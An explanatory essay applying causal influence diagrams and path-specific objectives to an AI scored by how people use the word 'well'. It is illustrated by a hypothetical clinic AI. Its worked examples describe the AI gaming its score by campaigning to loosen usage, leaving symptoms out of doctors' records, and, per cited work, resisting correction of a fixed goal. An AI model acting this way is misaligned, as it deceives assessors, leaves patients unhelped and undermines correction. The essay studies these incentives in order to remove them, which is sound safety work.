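# Path-specific objectives and causal influence diagrams for AI goals defined by how people use a concept

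## What happens when an AI's goal depends on how people use a word?

A path-specific objective is a goal for an AI system that counts only the effects of the system's actions that travel along causal paths the designer has chosen. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes such objectives for systems that can score well by changing something they should leave alone. One of its examples is a content recommender, which may perform better by making its users' preferences more predictable than by catering to the preferences they have. To find such opportunities, researchers draw a causal influence diagram, which graphs a decision, the things it affects and the resulting score.

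Suppose an AI's goal is to make people "well", and "well" covers whatever people take it to cover. "Well" is then the goal term, the word whose application determines the AI's score. Usage is the standard by which a community applies that word at a given time. The AI can raise its score either by improving people's health or by changing the usage. The published work on path-specific objectives deals with preferences, opinions and reward functions, so applying it to the usage of a word extends that work.

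### Why a designer might defer to usage

Nobody can write out in advance what "well" covers. Someone whose asthma is under control may count, and so may a ninety-year-old who tires after one flight of stairs, though a forty-year-old with the same stamina may not. Anyone who wrote a rule to handle these cases would soon find others they had not thought of.

Farquhar and colleagues list several reasons why a designer may be unable to write a reward for some part of the world, and these reasons apply fairly easily to "well". There may be no defensible ranking of the possibilities, or nobody may trust the designer to describe the one that exists. The designer may also think that others should set the standard. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to judges, who apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

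Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, takes a similar approach to ethical words. An ethical term used without further specification should mean "whatever it normally does when used in that context", and the document does not define "goodness" or "virtue". It defers to ordinary usage only in part, because it leaves the metaethical status of such terms to whatever the true metaethics implies and allows that Anthropic might want Claude's understanding of ethics to exceed that of people one day. It is also written as prose guidance and does not give a model a count of good outcomes to maximise.

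In philosophy, deference means letting other people's usage or judgment settle what one's own word applies to. Ordinary speakers do this all the time. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were the same. His word "elm" still applied to elms, because he relied on other speakers who could tell the trees apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labor. Most people who wear gold rings, for example, cannot test for gold and don't need to as long as they can consult someone who can.

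Burge (1979) extended the point from words to thoughts in *Individualism and the mental*. A man has many true beliefs about his arthritis and one false one, that it has spread to his thigh. When his doctor tells him that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, he gives up the false belief. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body, history and inner experience, in a community where doctors and informed laymen also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, so that the standard use includes his. There the word does not mean arthritis, and the man probably has no beliefs about arthritis at all. His thoughts differ between the two cases only because his community uses the word differently.

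Semantic externalism is the view that facts outside a speaker's head help determine what the speaker's words mean. Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, argues that even later usage plays a part. Jackman interprets the various forms of externalism in light of Gareth Evans's remark that someone who uses a word with the manifest intention of joining a practice uses it with the meaning it has in that practice. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply externalism to AI. They ask what makes the "550" on a bank's screen an assessment of a customer's creditworthiness, and argue that the answer lies in facts outside the program, such as its causal history. They add that existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on human beings to apply to AI unchanged.

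An opponent of Burge can reply that the patient has his own concept, which does cover thighs, and that what he says is true by that concept. This dispute matters less to an AI designer, who can write dependence on the community's usage into the objective instead of having to discover whether the AI's words depend on it.

Neither Putnam nor Burge holds that a change in usage changes the things a word used to apply to. In Burge's second community, people use "arthritis" for a wider class of ailments, but nobody's thigh ailment has turned into arthritis. Similarly, Putnam argues that "water" applied only to H2O in 1750, as it does now, even though a chemist then could not have told water from an imaginary liquid that looked and tasted like it. Only knowledge has changed since. On either account, an AI that persuaded everyone to call more patients "well" would therefore have cured nobody. The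 difficulty comes from the scoring rule. If the score counts the patients who are "well" by the standard in use on the day of assessment, a new standard produces a new score, whatever one thinks about the old meaning.

A designer could instead score the AI by how people use the word on the day it starts work. That would exclude the effects of the manipulation, but also those of medical progress, so an AI that runs for years would keep applying a standard that doctors had abandoned for good reasons.

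### Usage as an effect of the AI's actions

An AI can affect the standard that people apply. If it talks to patients, writes leaflets or advises the doctors who carry out the assessment, it has some influence on what patients and doctors call "well", even if nobody planned it. Anthropic expects people to form more and more of their beliefs through interactions with AIs, and warns that AIs might manipulate users in subtle as well as flagrant ways.

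This problem usually doesn't arise when people defer to each other, because the person who defers has little power over the people deferred to. The owner of a ring cannot make it gold by talking to assayers, and Burge's patient cannot widen the dictionary entry for "arthritis" on his own. But an AI that talks with a large share of the community can influence how people use a word, and the AI's score depends on that usage. In a causal model, usage is downstream of the AI's action.

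In a hypothetical example, an AI runs a clinic for 100 patients, and its score is the number who count as "well" when assessors review the results. At that time, people use "well" either strictly, only for patients without symptoms, or loosely, to also include patients who have symptoms but cope with them. The AI can either carry on as before, give the patients a new treatment, or run a publicity campaign that encourages people to use "well" more loosely.

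| Action | Patients who count as well, strict usage | Patients who count as well, loose usage | Chance that usage is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 40 | 70 | 0.1 |
| Treat | 60 | 80 | 0.1 |
| Publicity campaign | 40 | 70 | 0.9 |

If the AI carries on, 40 patients are free of symptoms, 30 cope and 30 do neither. Treatment changes these figures to 60, 20 and 20. The campaign changes only how people talk, so the patients are the same as if the AI had carried on. Under strict usage, treatment adds 20 patients to the count. At an untreated clinic, a switch from strict to loose usage adds 30 without making any patient feel better. The action with the best average score depends on both these counts and the chances in the last column.

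### Causal graphs and structural functions

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. The graph for the clinic has four variables: the action $A$, the patients' health $H$, the usage $Z$ at the time of assessment and the final count $U$ (the conventional letter for utility). The arrows are $A \to H$, $A \to Z$, $H \to U$ and $Z \to U$. There is no arrow from $A$ to $U$ because the action can change the count only by changing the patients' health or the usage.

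The missing arrow from $H$ to $Z$ is an assumption. It rules out, for example, people relaxing their standard because they see so many patients coping. Usage could also be placed in the graph differently.

Arrows show which variables depend on which, and structural functions specify how. Each function gives a variable's value from the variables with arrows into it and a chance factor, which stands for everything the model leaves out. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), whose definitions follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl, puts all the randomness into the chance factors, so once those have their values, the functions determine everything else. A structural causal model consists of the variables, the functions, the chance factors and their probabilities. It allows no loops, meaning that a variable cannot be among its own causes.

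For the clinic, a roll of a ten-sided die can serve as the one chance factor that matters. The functions are then as follows.

- Health $H$ is 60 symptom-free, 20 coping and 20 neither if the AI treats, and 40, 30 and 30 if it does anything else.
- Usage $Z$ is loose on a roll of 1 if the AI carries on or treats, and loose on any roll from 1 to 9 if it runs the campaign. Otherwise usage is strict.
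- The count $U$ is the number of symptom-free patients, plus the number who cope if usage is loose.

Suppose the AI treats and the die shows 5. Then health is 60, 20 and 20, usage is strict, and the count is 60. If the die showed 1 instead, the count would be 80. Across all rolls, treatment leads to a count of 60 with probability 0.9 and 80 with probability 0.1, as shown in the table.

The functions contain information that the table doesn't. Under a different rule, the campaign could produce loose usage on rolls from 2 to 10 without changing any of the probabilities. On a roll of 1, usage would then be loose without the campaign and strict with it, as might happen if the publicity annoyed people. The campaign affects the same community differently under the two rules, but no table of probabilities can distinguish them. This is partly why Everitt and colleagues use structural models, which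 can express effects on an individual case and be used to work out what would have happened in that case under different conditions.

### Interventions and "what would have happened"

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. The intervention $do(Z = \text{strict})$ replaces the structural function for $Z$ with the constant "strict", so the arrow from $A$ to $Z$ has no effect. The other functions stay the same. This is roughly like a ministry imposing a strict definition of "well" by decree. Under this intervention, the counts are 40 for carrying on, 60 for treating and 40 for the campaign.

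Setting a variable differs from observing it. In an introductory post on incentives, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example that wet ground is evidence of rain, but wetting the ground doesn't cause rain. In the clinic example, suppose an outsider doesn't know which of the three actions the AI chose and thinks them equally likely. If the outsider learns that usage became loose, the probability that the AI chose the campaign rises from one third to $0.9 / (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9)$, or about 0.82. If the outsider learns instead that a ministry imposed loose usage by decree, the probability stays at one third.

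A subscript marks the value a variable would take under an intervention. Everitt and colleagues call this value a potential response. $Z_{\text{campaign}}$ is the usage that would result if the AI ran the campaign, with the die roll unchanged. On a roll of 5, $Z_{\text{campaign}}$ is loose and $Z_{\text{carry on}}$ is strict.

One potential response can also be nested inside another, which makes it possible to follow an effect along a single route. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who may put a lecture online, which would affect students' test results both directly and through attendance. To isolate the part of the effect that passes through attendance, one can ask what the results would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. Everitt and colleagues ask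 the same kind of question about a recommender, namely how often a user would click on the usual posts if the user held the opinions that some other posts would have produced.

The clinic version is $U_{Z_{\text{campaign}}}$ in a case where the AI in fact carries on. Suppose the die shows 5. We first run the model with the campaign and keep only the resulting usage, which is loose. We then run the model again with the AI carrying on and the die still at 5, but put in the usage from the first run. The count is 70, whereas carrying on would ordinarily give 40, and the extra 30 comes entirely through usage.

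The same procedure works in the other direction, where the AI runs the campaign but $Z$ takes the value it would have had if the AI had carried on. This nested count is written $U_{\text{campaign},\, Z_{\text{carry on}}}$. On a roll of 5, the ordinary count for the campaign is 70 and the nested count is 40. For treatment, the ordinary count and the nested count $U_{\text{treat},\, Z_{\text{carry on}}}$ are both 60, because treating and carrying on lead to the same usage on every roll.

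A value of this kind is often called a nested counterfactual, and it can describe a situation that no single choice would produce. On a roll of 5, the clinic cannot both run the campaign and face the usage there would have been without it. The model still yields a number because each structural function works separately from the others and accepts any inputs.

### Causal influence diagrams

Everything so far treats the action as just another variable. To add an agent that chooses the action, a causal influence diagram sorts the nodes into three kinds. Decision nodes, which Farquhar and colleagues draw as squares, stand for the agent's choices. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, stand for what the agent is to maximise, and no arrows leave them. The remaining nodes are ordinary variables, which Everitt and colleagues call structure nodes. In the clinic example, $A$ is a decision node, $U$ is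 a utility node, and $H$ and $Z$ are structure nodes.

A decision node starts without a structural function. The agent supplies one by adopting a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does, possibly with some randomness. The diagram and its functions then form a structural causal model like the one above, and interventions and nested counterfactuals work as before. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility, or the expected sum of their utilities if there are several utility nodes.

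Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it chooses. The clinic AI, as described, knows nothing about the particular case. A survey of how people currently use "well" would be an ordinary node with an arrow into $A$. The usage at assessment could not have an arrow into $A$, because it comes after the choice and partly results from it, so the arrow would create a loop.

Influence diagrams began as an aid to human decision-makers. Everitt and colleagues use them to predict how a machine learning system will behave, based on the objective that training optimises and the environment the system acts in. These predictions require no knowledge of the system's internal workings, but they assume that the system is, in the words of Carey and colleagues, "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals. Carey and colleagues describe the predictions as imperfect. Their formal results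 cover only diagrams with one decision, but choosing a whole policy for a long series of steps can count as one decision.

In the clinic's diagram, the decision affects the utility through the patients' health ($A \to H \to U$) and through how people use the word ($A \to Z \to U$). The designer intended the first path. The utility depends only on the final count, so a clinic with untreated patients and loose usage, which has a count of 70, ranks above one with treated patients and strict usage, which has a count of 60.

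## How are usage, expert judgment and conceptual change drawn in a causal diagram?

The clinic's diagram has an arrow from usage to the count, $Z \to U$, which assumes that a patient counts as "well" whenever the standard in use on the day of assessment covers that patient. A designer who thinks that medical experts decide who is well, or that a whole community can be wrong about it, needs different arrows. The four versions of the clinic discussed here are constructed examples, but most of their parts come from published diagrams of AIs that learn or can alter their own reward functions.

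### Usage decides what counts

In the diagram used so far, "well" works rather like "fashionable". A coat is fashionable if enough people treat it as fashionable, so they cannot all be mistaken. Likewise, the community that uses "well" cannot have the wrong standard.

An arrow into a utility node represents a direct contribution to utility. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) sets out a procedure for building influence diagrams in which a variable gets no value node if it matters only through its effects. Patients presumably want to breathe easily and don't mind which standard the assessors apply, so a diagram of their interests would need no arrow from usage. The AI's score has an arrow from usage because the designer defined the score in terms of a word.

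Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse agents with a similar structure, which learn what to maximise while maximising it. Such an agent's actions affect what it learns, so the reward function is causally downstream of its policy. Their running example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor, asks one parent which to choose and takes the answer as final. Banking is the easier source of reward, at 10 against 1 for medicine. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child learns nothing by asking and in effect chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask. A clinic AI would be in the same position if it could choose between assessors from a strict medical school and those from a loose one.

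*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) draws the same kind of path for an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One setting determines whether each rock earns +1 or −1, another does the same for each diamond, and the agent can flip a setting by standing on its tile. The user wants only diamonds, but an agent that maximises its reward sets both to +1 and collects everything. In the clinic example, usage corresponds to these settings. The comparison is imperfect because the settings have an intended value and any other value is an error, whereas nobody designed the usage of "well" and some changes in it are improvements.

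### Experts judge by what they know and by a standard

Suppose the score $U$ is instead the number of patients whom a panel of doctors judges to be well. This applies Putnam's division of linguistic labor, in which speakers rely on experts to determine what a term applies to. The doctors' judgment $J$ depends on what they know about the patients, $K$, and on the standard they apply, $Z$. The AI can affect what they know by treating patients ($A \to H \to K \to J$) or by writing the records ($A \to K$), and it can affect their standard by talking to them ($A \to Z \to J$). Their judgment then determines the score ($J \to U$).

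A single node for "expert opinion" can hide whether the AI changed the experts' standard or their records. If the AI persuades the doctors at an untreated clinic to count the 30 patients who cope with their symptoms as being well, they will judge 70 patients to be well instead of 40. If it leaves those 30 patients' symptoms out of the records, doctors with a strict standard will also judge 70 to be well, so the single node would have the same value in both cases. With separate nodes for the standard and the records, an intervention that makes the standard strict brings the count back to 40 in the first case but leaves it at 70 in the second, where only accurate records would help.

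The philosophical reason for the separation is that "usage is a product of both meaning and belief" (Jackman, 2005, *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*). When doctors start calling more patients well, they may have changed their standard for wellness or only their opinion of the patients.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues likewise distinguish tampering with a reward function from tampering with its input. In another version of their grid world, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and an unaltered reward function counts the pictures as diamonds. They point out that a reward function is easy to query with any input, while the relation between the world and the input is not. Similarly, a researcher can discover doctors' standard by showing them invented case histories, but has to examine real patients to find out whether the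 records are accurate.

The same authors add a node for the relation between facts and observations and give it an intended range of variation, since an agent can also change what it observes in harmless ways, such as turning its head. In the clinic, this node would represent record-keeping. Nobody would want to prevent an AI from ordering more tests, even though doing so changes what the doctors know.

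If $J \to U$ is the only arrow into the count, the doctors cannot be wrong about a patient. Putnam's account allows for expert mistakes, since a brass ring is not gold even if an assayer says it is. A designer can allow for such mistakes by drawing $H \to U$ and $Z \to U$ instead and treating the doctors' judgment as evidence. The count is then the number of patients who in fact meet the doctors' standard. Hiding symptoms doesn't raise that number, but somebody still has to estimate it.

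### Usage is evidence of something else

The standard itself may also be wrong. If being well is a condition that medicine is still trying to understand, the diagram needs a hidden variable $W$ for what the condition actually is. It has arrows $W \to U$ and $W \to Z_1$, where $Z_1$ is the usage the AI observes before it acts ($Z_1 \to A$). The path $A \to H \to U$ remains, but no arrow runs from usage to the count.

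In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an early version of this idea, which he called "external reference semantics". He wanted an AI's ultimate goals to be hypotheses about Friendliness, something outside the AI, rather than a definition of it. An AI that aims at whatever its concept of Friendliness contains could succeed by rewriting the concept. An AI that aims at a fixed description would resist programmers who tried to correct the description, since a successor with different goals would do less to achieve its current ones. But if the AI aims at an external thing that the description only approximates, a correction gives it information about its target, so it has reason to accept the correction.

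On this account, what programmers say is evidence. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI is 90% confident that an action is Friendly. It believes that programmers call a Friendly action Friendly 80% of the time, almost never call it unFriendly and otherwise say nothing. They call an unFriendly action unFriendly 90% of the time, say nothing 9% of the time and mistakenly call it Friendly 1% of the time. If they say that the action is Friendly, the AI's confidence becomes

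$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.01} \approx 0.9986.$$

If the programmers say that the action is unFriendly, the probability that they are right is 99.90%. If they say nothing, the AI's confidence that the action is Friendly still rises, to 95.24%, because programmers are more likely to comment on bad actions. A single statement nearly settles the question only because the AI believes that the programmers know about Friendliness and that this knowledge causes what they type. In the clinic's diagram, the arrow $W \to Z_1$ represents the corresponding belief about usage.

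The programmers also typed in the AI's belief that they are reliable. Yudkowsky considered this circularity real but not fatal. He also warned that, without careful design, such goals become proxies for whatever signals adjust them, and that calling a goal's adjustable strength a "probability" doesn't make it one. Such a system has an arrow from usage to utility, regardless of what its designers call the variables.

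Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe a modern counterpart called direct learning. The intended reward function is hidden, and the agent learns about it from data that users provide. Their safety result for this design depends on several arrows being absent, including any arrow from the data to the state of the world. This last assumption looks doubtful when the data are usage, because what people call "well" affects who gets sick pay and who returns to work, and both affect health.

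Direct learning also requires the designer to specify how reliably usage tracks the hidden variable, because nobody observes that variable and so the AI cannot learn this from data. If the designer gets it wrong, the AI may dismiss a useful correction as uninformative.

There may also be no hidden variable to find. Armstrong and colleagues show this with the child and the parents. If the parents are certain to agree, either one's answer reveals a fact that existed before the child asked. Suppose instead that each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The child cannot shift the odds by choosing whom to ask, so the process looks like honest learning. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking her makes banking the right career and asking him makes medicine right, so no earlier fact settles which career is right. "Well" may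 be like this if doctors and patients disagree about it and the AI chooses which group to survey. It isn't obvious that anything supplies a hidden variable for "well" the way chemistry does for "gold".

### Later usage helps fix the meaning

Another possibility is that present usage leaves some cases open until later speakers settle them. Temporal externalists hold that what a word means today can depend partly on how people use it later.

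Jackman argues for this view from cases like that of Grant's zebra. Around 1820, the name "Grant's zebra" came into use for a type of zebra from Kenya, and a few years later a type from present-day Zimbabwe was named "Chapman's zebra". Taxonomists then discovered that the two types interbred near the Zambezi, with a gradual transition between them, and classed both as races of one species. If they had explored the Zambezi region before Zimbabwe, they would probably have applied "Grant's zebra" to the whole species. The speakers of 1820 are the same in both histories. Yet "Grant's zebra has striped feet", said in 1820, is true in the actual history and false in the other, where the name also covers southern zebras without striped feet. Later speakers in both histories think they have learned more about Grant's zebras, not changed what the name means, and they interpret their predecessors accordingly.

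The philosopher Jessica Brown objected that people do not defer to future usage. Suppose linguists in 1820 had a well-supported theory that the name would spread to other zebras. The taxonomists would have expected the word's meaning to change, and would not have doubted that Grant's zebra has striped feet.

Jackman agrees about the taxonomists but replies that it matters why usage changes. Some changes have only a pragmatic explanation. "Zipper" went from a brand name to a general term because the brand was so successful. Other changes are epistemic, meaning that people had good reasons to make them. People stopped calling whales fish because whales turned out to resemble mammals in more important ways. A linguist's forecast nearly always concerns pragmatic change, which gives nobody a reason to revise a belief. But if a zoologist predicted that people would stop calling sloths mammals because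 sloths had turned out to be cold-blooded and to lay eggs, a listener would have good reason to stop calling them mammals immediately. Jackman's temporal externalism covers only epistemic changes.

A critic can object that the listener is persuaded by the eggs and that future usage plays no part. Jackman responds that people who defer to living experts also defer to the experts' knowledge and reasons, yet nobody concludes that expert usage is irrelevant to meaning. This defends the comparison with ordinary deference fairly well. It gives less support to the claim that people should defer to future usage when present usage leaves several reasonable outcomes open, a question Jackman sets aside.

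A diagram of this view needs nodes for usage at several times, $Z_1$, $Z_2$ and so on, and a separate node $M$ for what the goal term applies to. Arrows run into $M$ from usage at each time and from the discoveries and arguments behind the changes, and $M$ and $H$ together determine the count. None of these arrows runs backwards in time. A goal scored in the tenth minute of a football match can become the winning goal because of later play, even though later play doesn't change the kick. Similarly, $M$ can concern a word in today's instructions and still come after the latest usage it depends on.

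$M$ is also distinct from the latest usage. The philosopher Gary Ebbs objected that future usage will one day be present usage, so a view like Jackman's erases the difference between what people believe and what is true. Jackman (2020), in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, replies that past, present and future use determine meaning together, in a way that allows any part of that use to be mistaken, however stable.

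*Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019) argues that the view can be true of some proper names and some natural kind terms, such as names of substances or species. "Well" is neither a proper name nor a natural kind term, so it is unclear whether the view applies to it.

If the view applies, it gives an influential AI a good deal of power over its own goal. In *Temporal Externalism, Normativity and Use*, Jackman imagines two groups of aliens who might have visited Earth in 1600, when the standard tests for gold did not exclude platinum. One group would translate "gold" as gold, the other as gold or platinum. Whichever group arrived first would make its own translation correct by influencing human usage. Jackman regards this as legitimate, because past usage does not settle how people should go on. An AI that talks to most of a community could likewise bring about a future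 in which its own interpretation of "well" had been right all along. It wouldn't need to deceive anyone. The taxonomists would have had good reasons in either history, and the order in which they explored Africa determined which ones. A clinic AI that decides which studies to run first might have a similar influence.

### Time steps and outside causes

The other diagrams need dates too. In their recommender example, Everitt and colleagues use one node for a user's original opinions and another for the user's opinions after the posts have affected them. The recommender can influence only the second. For the clinic, $Z_1$ is the usage when the AI acts and $Z_2$ is the usage at assessment. Usage affects who gets treatment, treatment affects health, and people who see many healthy patients may change their usage. Dates turn this loop into a chain, $Z_1 \to A_1 \to H_2 \to Z_3$.

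In the diagram that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use for tampering, the reward function at the next step depends on the present one, on the one the user intends, on the state of the world and on the agent's action. Usage can follow the same pattern if discoveries and arguments, $E$, take the place of the user's intentions:

$$P(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t, E_t, H_t, A_t).$$

In the clinic's original functions, a roll of 1 made usage loose whatever the AI did. That roll can represent a study which finds that patients who cope live as long as patients without symptoms. If the study is drawn as its own node, it occurs with probability 0.1 and makes usage loose by itself, while the campaign makes usage loose on rolls from 2 to 9. The overall chances stay the same, but the diagram now separates the 0.1 due to a discovery from the 0.8 due to publicity.

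Nobody can put a probability on a future medical discovery. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) defines causal decision models that repeat from one time step to the next and can have "open" variables, which have no assigned probability. A designer could make $E$ an open variable and work out what the AI would do after each possible discovery. If the AI does medical research itself, the diagram also needs an arrow from $A$ to $E$, and $E$ is no longer an outside cause.

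The steps should be short enough to keep different causes of change apart. With one step per year, a campaign in March and a study in September would appear to affect usage at the same time. Even with dates, there is a limitation that Everitt and colleagues note: causal diagrams don't handle causal relationships that themselves change well. If the doctors ignore the AI at first and later consult it about every case, its influence on their usage changes even though the arrow stays the same.

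### Many speakers in one node

A single node for usage leaves out the differences between speakers. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which models values rather than words, represents each person separately. Each simulated user has an AI assistant with its own model of that user's values. The user's values move towards the average of their nearest neighbours' values and towards the assistant's model, which may be out of date. One node for the whole community could not represent an AI that influences one person, who then influences their neighbours.

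An average also doesn't show whose usage affects the score. Suppose a town of 1,000 people includes the clinic's five assessors. If the AI persuades only those five to use "well" loosely, the share of loose speakers rises by half a percentage point, but the count changes as much as if it had persuaded the whole town.

Because usage is an average over speakers, it is unclear what an intervention on it would be. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) explains that setting such a variable need not determine what the individuals do, so the instruction $do(Z = \text{loose})$ does not specify which speakers change. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) describes how this makes the effects of an aggregated variable hard to interpret, because they mix unlike comparisons.

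The direction of an arrow can depend on whose behavior is changed, as *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) shows with a small model that is easily applied to the clinic. Suppose patients in one district pick up their usage from doctors, while doctors in another pick it up from patients. Someone who can influence only the doctors in the first district will find that doctors' average usage affects patients' average usage. Someone who can influence only the patients in the second will find that patients' average usage affects doctors' average usage.

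*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) proves that, in certain cases, a model of the averages matches the detailed model exactly. The general requirement is that any two changes among individuals that produce the same average also have the same further effects. *Phenomenological Causality* questions whether everyday causal claims often meet this requirement, and the town with five assessors clearly does not. Giving the assessors and everyone else separate nodes would solve most of the problem there.

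### Why the arrows must be causal

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that an arrow means one variable may affect another, while the absence of any directed path from one variable to another means the first has no effect on the second. A designer who wants to show that an AI has nothing to gain from changing usage therefore relies on missing arrows, and a good fit to observed frequencies doesn't justify leaving arrows out. Everitt and colleagues demonstrate this in an appendix to *Agent Incentives* with pairs of diagrams that have different arrows but agree on the probabilities of every variable under every policy.

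One of their pairs can be adapted to a simpler clinic, where the AI either continues as before or runs the campaign, and usage is loose exactly when it runs the campaign. The correct diagram has the path $A \to Z \to U$. A rival diagram has the arrows $A \to Z$ and $A \to U$, as if the campaign raised the count directly and changed usage as a by-product. Both predict strict usage and a count of 40 if the AI continues as before, and loose usage and a count of 70 if it runs the campaign. But if a ministry imposed strict usage during the campaign, the correct diagram predicts a count of 40 and the rival predicts 70. In the rival, no path runs through usage to the count, so an analyst who trusted it would conclude that the AI gains nothing by influencing usage, and would miss what *Agent Incentives* calls an instrumental control incentive. Both diagrams are valid under some older definitions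 of a causal influence diagram.

In the other pair, one arrow points the wrong way. Suppose a study makes usage loose, and the AI observes the usage and adjusts its treatment, which gives the path $E \to Z_1 \to A$. If usage is loose exactly when the study has appeared, reversing the first arrow to $Z_1 \to E$ changes none of the probabilities. But then no path leads from the study to the AI's decision, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the AI ignores medical discoveries.

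## When does the AI gain by changing how the word is used?

The clinic AI chooses whichever action has the highest expected count. The expected counts follow from the chances of strict and loose usage:

- Carry on: $0.9 \times 40 + 0.1 \times 70 = 43$
- Treat: $0.9 \times 60 + 0.1 \times 80 = 62$
- Publicity campaign: $0.1 \times 40 + 0.9 \times 70 = 67$

The AI therefore runs the campaign, which helps no patient. The campaign's expected count is 67. If the AI campaigns but usage takes the value it would have had if the AI had carried on, the expected value of this nested count is 43. The campaign's lead of 24 over carrying on therefore comes entirely through usage. The table gives the expected count for each action with its own usage and with the usage another action would have produced.

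| Action | Its own usage | Usage as if the AI had carried on | Usage as if the AI had campaigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 43 | 43 | 67 |
| Treat | 62 | 62 | 78 |
| Publicity campaign | 67 | 43 | 67 |

### The instrumental control incentive

An agent has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on a variable if its expected utility under an optimal policy depends on its influence over that variable. In the formal definition by Everitt and colleagues, there is an ICI on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

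$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D].$$

Here $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes before it decides. In the clinic, it observes nothing. The right-hand side is the expected utility of the optimal policy. The left-hand side is the expected utility when the agent follows the same policy but $X$ takes the value it would have had under another decision $d$. An earlier version by Carey and colleagues makes explicit that one such decision is enough. For the clinic, the optimal policy is the campaign, $X$ is usage and $d$ is carrying on. The two sides differ (43 and 67), so the AI has an ICI on usage.

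The definition requires only a difference, in either direction. If the AI campaigned but health were at the level that treatment produces, its expected count would be $0.1 \times 60 + 0.9 \times 80 = 78$. So the campaigning AI has an ICI on health too, although it does nothing for anyone's health. An ICI means that influence over the variable would affect the score, but the agent may still prefer to use its one action on something else.

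### Reading the incentive off the graph

To check the inequality, a designer needs the functions and probabilities, but often knows only the arrows. For this case, Everitt and colleagues prove a graphical criterion. A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one choice of functions and probabilities produces that incentive. A diagram with one decision admits an ICI on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node.

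One half of the proof shows that without such a path there is no ICI. If no path leads from the decision to $X$, changing the decision never changes $X$, whatever the chance factors are, so giving $X$ the value it would have had under another decision leaves it unchanged. If no path leads from $X$ to a utility node, changing $X$ does not change the utility. In both cases, the two sides of the inequality are equal.

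The other half is to construct an ICI in any diagram that contains such a path. Suppose the decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1. If the decision stays at 1 but $X$ takes the value it would have had if the decision were 0, the variables after $X$ copy that 0 and the utility falls from 1 to 0.

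Breaking the path from the AI's output to its reward at either end is enough to remove the incentive to influence the world along it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a question-answering system that earns reward for correct answers. If it predicts a company's bankruptcy and investors believe it, the prediction may cause the bankruptcy, so the system can gain by influencing the world. A proposed safeguard tosses a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer but the reward is always 0, which removes the arrow from the world to the reward. On tails, nobody reads the answer and the system is rewarded for accuracy, which removes the arrow from the answer to the world. Similarly, a clinic AI that forecasts which patients doctors will call "well" could make its forecasts come true if the doctors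 read them.

### The four diagrams of usage

How people use the word determines what it covers. The path $A \to Z \to U$ runs through usage, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on usage. The counts of 43 and 67 confirm that the clinic has one.

**Experts judge.** If the doctors' judgment determines the score, the diagram admits an ICI on their standard ($A \to Z \to J \to U$) and another on what they know ($A \to K \to J \to U$). The AI can gain more from the second, since leaving the coping patients' symptoms out of the records gives a count of 70 on every roll of the die, while the campaign gives an expected 67. If the score instead counts the patients who in fact meet the doctors' standard, the second incentive disappears, because no path leads from the records to the count. But the arrow $Z \to U$ remains, so the AI still has a reason to campaign.

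**Usage is evidence.** The AI cannot change the usage $Z_1$ that it observes before it acts. It can change later usage $Z_2$, but there is no arrow from $Z_2$ to the count of well patients, which depends only on the patients' health and the hidden condition $W$. With a single decision, the criterion therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on usage at either time. If coping patients are not really well, an untreated clinic has 40 well patients no matter how people use the word "well".

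This verdict assumes that later usage has no effect on health. If it does affect health, for example through sick pay, there is a path $A \to Z_2 \to H_3 \to U$, and the AI may again gain by changing usage.

**Later usage helps fix the meaning.** On the temporal externalist view, specifying "well" as people mean it today doesn't rule out an incentive to change usage. The instruction fixes which word counts, but what that word applies to, $M$, depends partly on later usage, which the AI can influence. The path $A \to Z_2 \to M \to U$ is therefore still there, and the diagram admits an ICI on later usage.

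Jackman's version of the view counts only changes that people had good reasons to make. Publicity alone would then not change $M$, and the campaign would be worth no more than carrying on. But an AI that does medical research can choose which discoveries come first, which gives the path $A \to E \to M \to U$. If it could be sure of finding a study that gives doctors good reason to adopt the loose standard, running that study would yield a count of 70 with the clinic's patients untreated, compared with 62 for treating them.

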